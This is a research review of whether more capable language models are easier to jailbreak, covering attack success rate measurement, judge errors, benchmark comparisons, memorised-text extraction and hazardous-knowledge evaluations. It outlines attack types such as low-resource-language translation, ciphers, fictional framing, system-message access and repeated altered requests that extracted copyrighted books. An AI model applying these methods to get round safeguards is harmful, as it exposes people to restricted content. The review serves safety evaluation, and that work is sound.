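# Whether More Capable Language Models Are Easier to Jailbreak: Mechanisms and Scaling Evidence

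## The question and the steps between a request and a restricted answer

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from an enormous body of text and can answer questions, write code or summarise documents. Developers train the models they release to refuse certain requests, such as requests for instructions to build a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer such a request anyway. People have been finding jailbreaks since ChatGPT's release, and models have become far more capable over the same period. Greater capability could make jailbreaking easier or harder. A more capable model can provide more of what an attacker might want and can understand requests written in more unusual ways, but it may also be better at recognising what the attacker is after.

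"Easier to jailbreak" has at least two meanings. It can mean that the model refuses less often, or that the attacker gets more correct information. A model can become easier to jailbreak in one sense and harder in the other.

### What a model withholds

Restricted information is content that a model holds or can work out, but that its developer wants it to withhold. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a public document on how the company's models should behave, gives several examples. The models should not provide detailed, actionable steps for illicit or harmful activities, including any step towards making or obtaining chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They should not give out private information about people, even if it is available online, so they may share a mayor's office number but not the mayor's personal mobile number. They should also decline to reproduce the full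 lyrics of a song still under copyright.

Often a model may discuss a topic but not give certain details. In OpenAI's example, a model may explain what methamphetamine is and why it is dangerous, but may not give precise quantities, temperatures or durations for making it. This distinction matters for measuring jailbreaks, because a jailbroken model that gives only generalities about the topic has released only what it would have given in response to an ordinary question.

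*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), an early analysis of why safety training fails, uses the wider term "restricted behaviours" for anything that a safety-trained model has learned to avoid. This includes misinformation, where there may be no secret to extract. Jailbreak tests often mix requests of this kind with requests for secret information. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark with eleven hazard categories, ranging from indiscriminate weapons to hate and defamation.

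### How a model comes to hold it and withhold it

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of an AI system into stages. Developers first collect text from across the internet and clean it, and at this stage they can remove documents that contain dangerous knowledge. In the next stage, pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months and learns a broad base of information, both wanted and unwanted.

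Post-training then shapes what the model does with that information. Instruction tuning trains the model on examples of requests and good responses, so that it answers a question where it might otherwise just continue the text. Safety training teaches it to refuse certain requests. Both rely largely on worked examples and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards some outputs and penalises others. Some developers add adversarial training, which exposes the model to known kinds of attack and rewards it for refusing them.

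Safety training mostly leaves a model's knowledge in place. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) wanted to use language models as attackers, but safety-trained models usually refuse to do this. They therefore trained 22 open models a little further on close to 1,500 harmful examples, which removed the refusals while preserving the models' general capabilities. Machine "unlearning" tries to remove the knowledge itself, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current methods as fragile and liable to affect other capabilities.

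The last layer consists of outer safeguards, which are filters and monitors separate from the model that check what goes in and what comes out. Companies can add them when they combine a model with other software to make a product, as OpenAI did with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Someone attacking a chat product may have to get past both the model's training and these safeguards, while someone who privately runs a downloaded open model can leave the safeguards off.

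### Jailbreaks and the attack success rate

Wei and colleagues define a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic response to a forbidden request by submitting a modified version of it. They classify the results as refusals or on-topic responses and count the rest as unclear, including cases where the model did not understand the modified request. They do not score accuracy, but they note that jailbroken responses often looked informative and accurate.

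A universal jailbreak is one reusable attack that works on most harmful requests in a domain. The research organisation FAR.AI puts the threshold at more than three quarters in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

The usual yardstick is the attack success rate, or ASR, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets an answer judged to comply. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, break it into its working parts. There is a set of base requests $r_1, \dots, r_n$, a transformation $t$ that disguises or reframes each one, the model $M$ that responds, and a judge $J$, a person or a program, that looks at the response beside the original request and returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. With one attempt per request,

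$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(M(t(r_i)),\, r_i\big).$$

ASR depends on the number of attempts allowed per request. Panfilov and colleagues count a request as broken if any of up to 25 attempts succeeds, which gives a rate at least as high as a single attempt would, and often much higher. Even if judges made no mistakes, an ASR reported without the number of attempts would be incomplete.

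### Four things that "bigger" can mean

Studies of how ASR changes with capability have used at least four quantities to represent capability. Readers can easily mistake a result about one for a result about another.

**Parameter count** is the number of adjustable weights in a model. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) compares models by parameter count. One of its two model families, Pythia, is well suited to this comparison because its models range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters but were all trained on the same public dataset of about 300 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

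**Training breadth** is how much material the model learned from and how varied it was. The study's other family, Qwen2.5, was trained on 18 trillion tokens, about sixty times as many as Pythia. In one classification task, the model has to pick the more helpful of two replies. The largest and smallest Pythia models both scored 0.609 in their worst runs, while a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters, less than a twentieth the size of the largest Pythia, scored 0.670. The families differ in other ways too, so this comparison does not isolate training data as the cause, but it does show that parameter count is a poor stand-in for capability across families. Howe and colleagues also found that size made less difference to robustness within Qwen2.5 than within Pythia. Qwen2.5's narrower range of sizes is part of the reason, and they suspect that its huge training set is another.

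**Benchmark capability** is a model's score on general tests of knowledge and reasoning, such as MMLU-Pro, the broad multiple-choice exam that Panfilov and colleagues use. This score can rise without any change in the model's size. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 once in an ordinary set-up and once with maximum reasoning before each answer, and plotted the results as two separate points. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier gains came largely from bigger models, more data and more computation in initial training, while recent gains have increasingly come from post-training and extra computation at the time of use.

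**Release date** is the loosest of the four, since a developer can change everything between releases. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) compares four generations of Google's Gemma models, using versions with 7, 9, 12 and 31 billion parameters. A trend across them could come from size, training text, safety training or any mixture of these.

### From request to usable answer

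For an attacker to come away with something usable, four things have to happen. The model has to know the material, or be able to work it out. It has to understand the request through whatever disguise the attack puts on it. It has to comply, which for a commercial product also means that the outer safeguards let the exchange through. And the answer has to be accurate. Writing $K$, $U$, $C$ and $A$ for these events, the share of requests that end in a usable answer is

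$$P(\text{usable}) = P(K)\cdot P(U \mid K)\cdot P(C \mid K, U)\cdot P(A \mid K, U, C).$$

This is bookkeeping. It is true of any model by the rules of probability and explains nothing by itself. Its use is in showing where a change comes from. Take two models with invented numbers:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the material | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Understands the disguised request, if it knows | 0.4 | 0.95 |
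| Complies, if it knows and understands | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Answers accurately, if all of the above | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| **Usable answers (product of all four)** | **about 0.05** | **about 0.15** |
| **ASR that counts only understanding and complying** | **0.32** | **0.19** |

The large model refuses far more often, and its ASR is lower by about two fifths. It also gives the attacker three times as many usable answers. Someone who looked only at the ASR would call it the safer model. (The ASR row assumes that each model understands and complies at the same rate on material it does not know. A model with no idea of the answer can still comply, by making something up.)

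The "if" in each row limits which requests the rate covers. Compliance is the rate among requests that the model knows about and has understood, and accuracy is the rate among those it then answers. One therefore cannot multiply a knowledge score from one study by a refusal rate from another. If a developer concentrates its safety training on biology, and the model also knows most about biology, the average refusal rate over all topics will understate how often the model refuses questions it could have answered. Similarly, a score on ordinary questions may overstate accuracy under attack, because a jailbreak can itself make answers worse, a loss that researchers call the jailbreak tax.

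In practice, a model may fail to give a restricted answer because it cannot decode the request. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) dropped one simple cipher from its tests because none of its models could decode it. For the same reason, it excluded Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, from a second encoding test but kept two larger Qwen2.5 models. An ASR for the small model would have looked like evidence of robustness when it actually measured reading ability. Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern in transcripts of Claude models answering disguised graduate-level science questions. The strongest of the three models they checked decoded ciphers that the weakest could not, and decoding success correlated closely with correct answers (0.79).

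This makes a low ASR ambiguous. Three of the five larger systems that Maple and colleagues tested gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than when asked the same requests plainly. The systems may have been robust to the attacks, but they may also have failed to interpret the altered prompts, or refused them because they looked like jailbreaks, regardless of what they asked for. The judging may also have affected the result. The benchmark's developers advise reading safety scores alongside capability scores because "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe".

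A model that complies with a restricted request may still give a wrong answer. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, rechecked responses that existing benchmarks had labelled as successful jailbreaks, checking the individual steps against web sources and whether they were in the right order. On three of four benchmarks, they reclassified between 22% and 51% of the sampled successes as invalid. This standard is strict, and they present it as a complement to refusal-based scoring. For some harms, refusal is the only acceptable response, and even a wrong answer is a failure of the safety training.

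Not every category of request needs all four steps. Hate speech requires almost no special knowledge and has no correct answer, so ASR is a nearly complete measure for such requests, but a much less complete one for weapons instructions.

### Two expectations

Before looking at any data one can make a decent case in either direction.

More capable models may be easier to jailbreak because they have more abilities for an attacker to exploit and understand more ways of phrasing a request. Wei and colleagues point out that pretraining uses a larger and more diverse dataset than safety training does, so a model has abilities that its safety training never covered. A bigger model has more of them. A strong model will answer a request written in a rare language or an obscure encoding, where a weak model would return nonsense. Filters may also lag behind the models they monitor. The UK AI Security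 Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a government assessment of leading systems, gives the example of an attacker and a capable model conversing in an encoding that a weaker monitoring model cannot read.

The optimistic view is that more capable models should be harder to jailbreak because refusing well is a skill. A model needs general intelligence to recognize that a bedtime story or a chemistry exercise is really a request for harmful instructions. Panfilov and colleagues state that more capable models are better at following safety guidelines and at reasoning about what a user intends. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the AI Security Institute's attacks on leading models, Xander Davies recalled that when he entered the field, people thought slightly smarter models might understand the situation well enough that nobody could get harmful answers out of them. He had not yet seen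 evidence that this understanding was the main cause of improvement, and credited developers' effort and investment instead.

These two cases conflict less than they seem to, because the pessimist's is mainly about the table's rows for knowledge, understanding and accuracy, while the optimist's is mainly about compliance. Both involve understanding, since the ability that lets a model decode a disguised request might also let it recognise that it should refuse. Whether it does depends on whether safety training covers requests in that form. The invented numbers assume a large effect of the kind the optimist expects, with compliance falling from 0.8 to 0.2 as understanding rises, but usable answers still triple.

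Between the small model and the large one, the product of the three factors other than compliance rises nearly thirteenfold, from 0.06 to about 0.77. Compliance would have to fall to about 0.06 just to keep usable answers level. But because a probability cannot exceed 1, perfect knowledge, understanding and accuracy would raise the large model's usable answers by only about 30%. From there on, for the same set of questions, better refusals would easily outweigh further gains in capability. A pessimist would reply that the questions do not stay the same, since a more capable model can help with harder requests that nobody would have bothered to put to the small one.

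## How attack success is measured and when two rates can be compared

A more capable model can help with harder requests, so testers have to choose which requests to include. This is one of several choices that can change an attack success rate by tens of percentage points even when the model stays the same. Any claim that jailbreaking gets easier or harder with capability compares at least two such rates, so it depends on all of these choices.

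### The choices behind one number

Testers start with a list of requests that a model should refuse, but some lists include harmless requests. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 requests from a large comparison of jailbreaks by Chu and colleagues, in which models had answered between 31% and 52% of the requests without any attack. Of the ten requests about political activities, they found that one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. Answering an allowed request still raises a model's ASR, even though it breaks no policy.

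Maple and colleagues chose the requests for the MLCommons benchmark by running about 12,000 public prompts on 12 models. They kept the prompts that drew an unsafe answer from at least two models, then shortlisted the 75 in each hazard category that the most models had handled safely. Two reviewers chose 24 per category from these, 264 in all. This selection favours requests that models usually refuse, which leaves refusals for an attack to overcome but also lowers the rate of unsafe answers without an attack.

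The choice of attacks affects the measured success rate at least as much. In the same benchmark, role-play and template attacks drew unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, while encoding tricks and small text perturbations did so between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time. Adding more weak attacks would lower the average, even though a real attacker would stop using them.

ASR also depends on the number of tries per request and on sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of each word. Chouldechova and colleagues put 100 requests to two versions of Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, under 49 settings. The ASR for a single answer stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose steadily with temperature.

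For example, suppose a model always answers 20 of 100 harmful requests and never answers the other 80. Its ASR is 20% whether each request is tried once or 49 times. If instead every request has a 20% chance of being answered on each try, one try still gives an ASR of 20% on average, but 49 tries will get answers to practically all of the requests. Raising the temperature moved Llama 2 some way from the first situation towards the second.

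The judge needs a definition of success to label responses. For most categories, Maple and colleagues count a response as unsafe if it gives actionable help or merely treats the harmful act as acceptable.

Finally, the tester averages the results, which can hide large differences between models. Across the eight open models in the MLCommons benchmark, attacks raised the rate of unsafe answers by an average of 7.57 percentage points. The three smallest models had an average rise of about 21 points, so the average for the five larger ones was close to zero.

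### Two conditions for a comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as a survival rate in a medical trial estimates how a wider group of patients would fare. Defining that probability requires specifying which requests matter, what counts as success and what the attacker is allowed to do. They argue that two ASRs are comparable if they meet two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, is that comparing the underlying probabilities would actually support the claim. The second, measurement validity, is that each ASR accurately measures its underlying probability. Increasing the sample size does not correct a failure to meet either condition.

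Their main example of a failed comparison comes from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which tested two attacks on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The paper's own attack, which varied the sampling settings, scored 0.89. The other, which searched for a disruptive string of text to add to the request, scored 0.31. Huang and colleagues concluded that their attack was more effective. But it drew 392 answers to each request and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while the text-search attack refined its string over 500 steps and then drew a single answer.

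If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is $1-(1-p)^K$. With $p = 0.01$ and $K = 392$, that is 98%. The score of 0.89 estimates how often at least one of 392 answers succeeds, while 0.31 estimates how often a single answer does. The sampling attack may still be better, but comparing these two scores can't establish that.

Allowing many tries can make an attack look effective when it adds little to repeating the plain request. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of Chu's 160 requests, unaltered, to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 fifty times at a high temperature. At least one answer succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in Chu's study scored 88% on that model with a similar number of tries. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little, but many of the other jailbreaks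 scored below 60%.

Conceptual coherence in a comparison across models requires testing each model with the same requests, the same number of tries and the same freedom for the attacker. Measurement validity is harder to achieve, because the same judge may make different mistakes on different models.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Suppose an attack truly succeeds on a share $\alpha$ of requests. The judge recognises a share $s$ of the real successes, which is its sensitivity, and wrongly counts a share $f$ of the failures as successes, which is its false-positive rate. On average the test will report

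$$\text{observed} = s\alpha + f(1-\alpha),$$

and solving for $\alpha$ gives

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed} - f}{s - f}.$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) traces this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the correction requires a judge that does better than random guessing, so that $s$ is larger than $f$.

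Suppose a judge measures a 10% attack success rate on both model A and model B, and catches 90% of real successes on each. The judge produces more false positives on B, perhaps because B often discusses a topic at length before refusing.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed ASR | 10% | 10% |
| Sensitivity, $s$ | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| False-positive rate, $f$ | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Real successes counted, per 1,000 requests | 82 | 22 |
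| Failures counted as successes, per 1,000 requests | 18 | 78 |
| **True rate** | **about 9%** | **about 2%** |

Model A is nearly four times as easy to jailbreak as model B, but the published figures would show no difference. If both had scored 80% instead, the same judge errors would barely affect the comparison, since the corrected rates would be about 89% and 88%. False positives distort the results most when success is rare, because almost every answer is then a failure that the judge could mistake for a success. Comparisons among the best-defended models are therefore the most affected by this error.

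Comparing two models' ASRs can be misleading even when the judge is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each have a true ASR of 50%, with a judge that labels 80% of answers correctly on each. The measured ASRs are 60% and 46%, because the judge's errors are more often false positives on the first system and missed successes on the second. They also cite a real case in which two judges often mislabeled one kind of safe response from Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, as harmful, but rarely made that mistake on other models.

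*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives broader evidence that judge errors vary. It uses 6,642 human labels for answers from four open models, ranging from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, under several kinds of attack. It found that the accuracy of automated judges varied with the attack, the model and the topic, and was often close to chance. These figures overstate the problem, because people labelled only answers that another automated judge had already called harmful, which excludes most of the plain refusals that are easy to score. The result still casts doubt on small differences in ASR, since false positives account for the difference between models A and B in the table.

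Such errors may depend on the capability of the model being attacked. If weak models ramble more under attack, and a judge mistakes rambling for compliance, measured ASR will fall with capability even when the true rate is flat. If strong models are better at sounding helpful while withholding the details, and the judge counts those responses as successes, measured ASR will rise with capability instead.

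Researchers can correct the measured rate by having people label a sample of answers, estimating $s$ and $f$ from it, and applying the formula. But reusing one set of error rates for several models assumes that the judge errs equally on all of them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that the correction becomes unstable when $s$ and $f$ are close together. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each model and attack, which jailbreak studies rarely do.

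Error rates measured on one set of answers can be badly wrong for another, as the MLCommons benchmark shows. On 859 answers with human labels, its judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. In the benchmark itself, it flagged only 18.65% of all answers under attack. With these numbers, the formula gives an impossible true rate of about minus 42%. The judge must have wrongly flagged a much smaller share of safe answers in the benchmark than in the labelled set, perhaps because the benchmark contained more plain refusals. Maple and colleagues advise against treating their absolute rates as precise. They grade each system relative to a reference system scored by the same judge, which corrects for errors common to all systems but not for those that differ between them.

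### One set of attacks under three judges

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) scored the same attacks with three judges, so its results show how much the choice of judge can matter. It ran eight types of attack on three small open models, Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using the same 50 harmful requests each time. Keyword matching counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no phrase from a list of refusals. A classifier trained on human preferences gave each answer a risk score. A larger language model, Qwen3-30B, followed written instructions to assess whether the answer refused and how specific and convincing it was.

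One attack translated the requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The table gives that attack's success rate over all three models, then each model's average over all eight attacks.

| Judge | Translation attack | Vicuna | Qwen3 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 96.0% | 87% | 74% | 45% |
| Trained classifier | 62.7% | 28% | 18% | 15% |
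| Qwen3-30B with instructions | 2.7% | 47% | 23% | 10% |

Translation was the most successful of the eight attacks according to keyword matching and the classifier, but the least successful according to Qwen3-30B. The researchers read the 50 final answers from Vicuna and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping.

The judges differ in more than strictness. An attack that wraps the request in a fictional scenario scored zero on every model when the classifier judged it, but 37.3% when Qwen3-30B did. Nguyen and colleagues did not check Qwen3-30B against independent human labels, so its scores cannot be treated as ground truth either.

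The order of the models matters more to the capability question than the order of the attacks, and all three judges ranked the models the same way. Vicuna had the highest average attack success rate, Qwen3 the second highest and Llama 2 the lowest. The size of the gap varied considerably, however. Vicuna's average was about twice Llama 2's under keyword matching and the classifier, but nearly five times as high under Qwen3-30B. With only three models, this is weak evidence that rankings hold across judges, but it shows fairly clearly that the slope of a trend line can depend on the judge.

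Nguyen and colleagues also changed how two attacks on Vicuna used their tries, keeping Qwen3-30B as the judge. At first, an attack that rewrites the request over several rounds ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each, while the fictional-scenario attack got one answer. Rewriting succeeded 64% of the time and the fictional scenario 32%. The researchers then allowed the fictional attack five answers and limited rewriting to a single search of up to five rounds. The fictional attack succeeded 66% of the time and rewriting 16%. Rewriting had lost starting points as well as tries, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. The researchers ran it only once and do not claim that the differences are statistically significant, but chance alone seems unlikely to explain an 82-point change in the gap between the attacks.

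Extra tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of failed answers as successes, and its errors are independent, then 50 failed answers have a 39.5% chance of producing at least one false success. A judge that is accurate on single answers can therefore be unreliable for a test that counts the best of many. When Nguyen and colleagues put each request to Llama 2 once, without any attack, all three judges recorded no successes. With 100 answers per request, the success rate was 100% by keyword matching, 80% by the classifier and 50% by Qwen3-30B. One researcher's informal reading put it at about 42%. So much of the rise under keyword matching came from judging errors, but probably not all of it.

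### Two tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro

In 2026, two organisations tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and got seemingly opposite results. In Maple and colleagues' test, it was one of the three models that seemed safer under attack than when asked plainly. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reported that FAR.AI's attacks on the same model succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested.

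The MLCommons and FAR.AI results can both be true because they measure different things. MLCommons measured the average effect of eleven known attacks across all its hazard categories, including hate and sexual content. It sent each attack as a single message and did not adapt it to the model's replies. FAR.AI looked for individual attacks that would work on this model, using requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused all of these requests when asked directly, but one attack succeeded every time and two others succeeded 99.6% of the time.

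Averaging across attacks can hide one that always works. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 11% of plain requests, the average for the eight models in the MLCommons benchmark. If one of the benchmark's eleven attacks always worked and the other ten always failed, the model's rate under attack would be 9%, so it would appear safer under attack than without one. MLCommons withholds the results of individual attacks on individual models, so outsiders can't check whether something similar happened with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

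The attackers also had different access. Two of FAR.AI's attacks used the system message, which holds a developer's standing instructions to the model, and one of those also wrote the opening of the model's answer. MLCommons excluded both kinds of access. Access does not fully explain the difference in results, because FAR.AI's most successful attack needed only an ordinary message and took about 15 minutes. FAR.AI's result is more useful for judging whether a determined person could misuse the model, since such a person needs only one attack that works. The MLCommons figure is more informative about how the model handles a mixture of familiar tricks.

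Comparing two editions of the same benchmark is no more reliable. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) described version 0.5 of the MLCommons benchmark, and the headline numbers have since improved a great deal.

| | Version 0.5 (2025) | Version 1.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Open models tested | 39 | 8 |
| Requests | 1,200 | 264 |
| Unsafe answers when asked plainly | 20.1% | 11.1% |
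| Unsafe answers under attack | 39.9% | 18.7% |
| Increase under attack | 19.8 points | 7.6 points |
| Models safer under attack | 0 | 3 |
| Safe answers the judge wrongly flagged, in calibration | 29.7% | 37.9% |

Maple and colleagues warn against reading the smaller increase as evidence that models have become safer, because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed between the two versions. The models in version 0.5 came from a list of the top 100 open models, excluding any that failed to run. Version 1.0 used models selected by download count, with separate places for small and large ones. The average increase among the small models was close to the figure for version 0.5.

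Results for plain requests, without attacks, show how much the test changed. Models gave unsafe answers to 24.8% of requests about violent crime in version 0.5 and 1.6% in version 1.0. Models may have improved over the year, but that alone is unlikely to explain a sixteenfold drop, because MLCommons had meanwhile selected requests that most models handle safely.

The set of attacks could have changed the results just as easily. Goel and colleagues found that a few tactics had a large effect in version 0.5 while the weakest had almost none, and concluded that the benchmark's results "will depend critically on the choice of tactics".

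### Why old public attacks flatter new models

A researcher could avoid these problems by running the same public attacks on every new model and keeping everything else fixed, but the comparison can still fail the condition of conceptual coherence, because the developers of later models can read the attacks too. For a model released before an attack, the ASR estimates how well a new attack works, while for a model released afterwards, it estimates how well the attack works once the developer has had a chance to train against it.

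According to *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety testing, developers fix attacks that worked on earlier models, and test questions leak into safety training data, while attackers move on to methods that the old test does not contain. The survey calls the resulting model "seemingly safe". *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) adds that the danger grows with a benchmark's age and the amount of public material about it. It also hypothesizes that a model may gain just from learning the usual format of such tests, without having seen the questions.

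The clearest numbers come from safety classifiers that run outside the chat model. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared classifiers' accuracy on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new prompts that its researchers wrote and kept private. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate on the public prompts, fell from 91.0% to 33.8% on the private ones, and Nemotron-Safety-8B fell from 64.8% to 24.1%. Greater difficulty alone probably doesn't explain Qwen3Guard-8B's 57-point drop, because Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points on the same private prompts. Chat models may not show gaps of the same size.

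Developers do not always use the opportunity. FAR.AI's most successful attack on DeepSeek-V4-Pro was a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged. Testing with an old public attack can therefore make one company's new model look much safer than it is without doing the same for another's, which distorts comparisons between companies as well as trends over time.

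An old attack may work less well on newer models, even if they were not trained against it, because it was tuned to a model that is now obsolete. Maple and colleagues could not always reproduce the success rates in the original papers. Their possible explanations include that newer models are less susceptible and that attacks tuned to one model do not always work on others. Keeping the test set secret only partly prevents developers from training against it. MLCommons does not disclose which attacks it uses, but it takes them from published research and community submissions, so developers can still train against the same types.

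Blocking old attacks is a real improvement against the many would-be attackers who only copy what they find online, but it is much weaker evidence that a model can resist someone willing to spend an afternoon developing a new attack. To measure that resistance, testers have to develop new attacks for each model with similar effort. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* takes this approach by estimating what a reliable jailbreak of each model would cost, although the estimate depends on the testers' skill.

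## How much restricted information larger and more broadly trained models hold

Even a reliable jailbreak is useful only if the model has something to reveal. The first factor in the four-step breakdown, $P(K)$, is the probability that the model knows the requested material or can work it out. Researchers can measure this fairly precisely for memorised text, because they can check it word for word, but they have to rely on proxies for hazardous scientific knowledge.

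### Memorised text

The most common way of measuring memorisation follows *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022). A string $s$ is extractable with $k$ tokens of context if the training data contains a $k$-token passage $p$ directly followed by $s$, and the model outputs exactly $s$ when given $p$ and always picking the most likely next token. For example, a phone number is extractable if the model completes it correctly from the words that precede it in the training data.

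Carlini and colleagues tested GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters and the same 825-gigabyte training set, called the Pile. They gave each model sequences from the Pile with the last 50 tokens (about 25 words) missing, and counted how often it filled in the ending exactly. Their sample deliberately over-represented text that occurs many times in the Pile. The extractable share $M$ rose almost perfectly in line with the logarithm of the parameter count $N$, by 19 percentage points for each tenfold increase:

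$$M(N) \approx M(N_0) + 0.19\,\log_{10}\frac{N}{N_0}.$$

Doubling a model's size therefore added about 6 points. (The line can't continue forever, since a share cannot exceed 100%.)

A better ability to guess how a passage ends explains little of the increase in larger models. To test this, the researchers gave the same sequences to GPT-2 models, which are similar in size but were trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, against 40% for a GPT-Neo model of about the same size, and larger GPT-2 models did no better than smaller ones.

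Repetition and prompt length also had log-linear effects. The models rarely reproduced text that occurred only a few times in the Pile, but often reproduced text that occurred hundreds of times. The largest model completed 33% of sequences from 50 tokens of context and 65% from 450, so someone who already has much of a document can extract more of the rest. The rates were much lower for ordinary text, with the largest model completing 7% of 1,000-token sequences drawn at random and the smallest 4%.

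Training data could matter more than size. Meta's OPT models were trained on data that partly overlapped with the Pile but had been deduplicated, meaning that most repeated text was removed. Larger OPT models also memorised more, but at far lower rates. The 66-billion-parameter OPT model reproduced a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo, which had less than 1/500 as many parameters. Carlini and colleagues could not tell whether this was due to careful curation or just to differences between the datasets. A cleaner comparison used 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on the same web text with and without deduplication. For passages that had occurred fewer than 35 times, deduplication cut the memorised share from 3.6% to 1.2%.

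These models are all small by current standards, and completing 25 words is much less than reproducing a document. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tested whether models that anyone can download had memorised whole books. Meta's Llama 3 models had memorised about ten times as much of some books as the researchers' worst-case estimates. This led the researchers to try regenerating a book by giving the model one short passage from its start and then repeatedly feeding the model its own output. The method worked for a heavily memorised book.

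Commercial products add safety training and outer safeguards. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked for the continuation. If a model refused, they used an attack that resubmits the request with random small alterations until one gets through. Once a model complied, they kept asking for more, then measured how much of the book had come back in long, nearly word-for-word stretches. These are the results for the first Harry Potter novel:

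| Model | Altered requests needed | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | none | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4.0% mostly reflects that refusal, and it may have memorised much more. The other three figures are also lower bounds, since the researchers don't claim to have extracted as much as possible. They used different settings for each model and caution against using the results to compare the models' overall risk.

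The Harry Potter result is unusual. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised heavily, yet most of their experiments on eleven in-copyright books recovered 10% or less of the text. They did extract almost all of two of the books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. How much a model has memorised evidently varies widely between books, as one would expect if memorisation depends heavily on how often a text appears in the training data.

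### Hazardous knowledge

A model can know how to do something dangerous without having memorised any particular text about it. Testing for such knowledge directly would require a set of dangerous questions with expert answers. That set would be hazardous to publish, so testers mostly ask about legitimate science that would also help someone with bad intentions.

The UK AI Security Institute wrote two private tests, each with more than 280 open-ended questions, and compared models with experts who held PhDs in relevant subjects. The experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. In biology, the best models scored about 40% below the experts in 2022, overtook them in early 2024, and scored about 60% above them by late 2025, with an absolute score of roughly 61%. In chemistry, models overtook the experts in the third quarter of 2024. On questions about why a biology experiment had gone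 wrong, the best systems scored almost 90% above an expert baseline of 44%.

The institute also tested whether models could write complete laboratory protocols. Models first produced feasible ones in late 2024, and laboratory work has since confirmed that some can be carried out. In a separate study, non-experts with access to frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). For example, if 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, that ratio would imply that about 54% of the group with models had succeeded.

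High scores on question sets in 2025 overstated how much correct practical help a novice could get from a model. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts from a 2025 study in which novices did laboratory work with the help of language models. The mid-2025 models used in the study frequently gave incorrect advice. Models from 2026 were more accurate, so the gap between scores and practical help seems to be closing.

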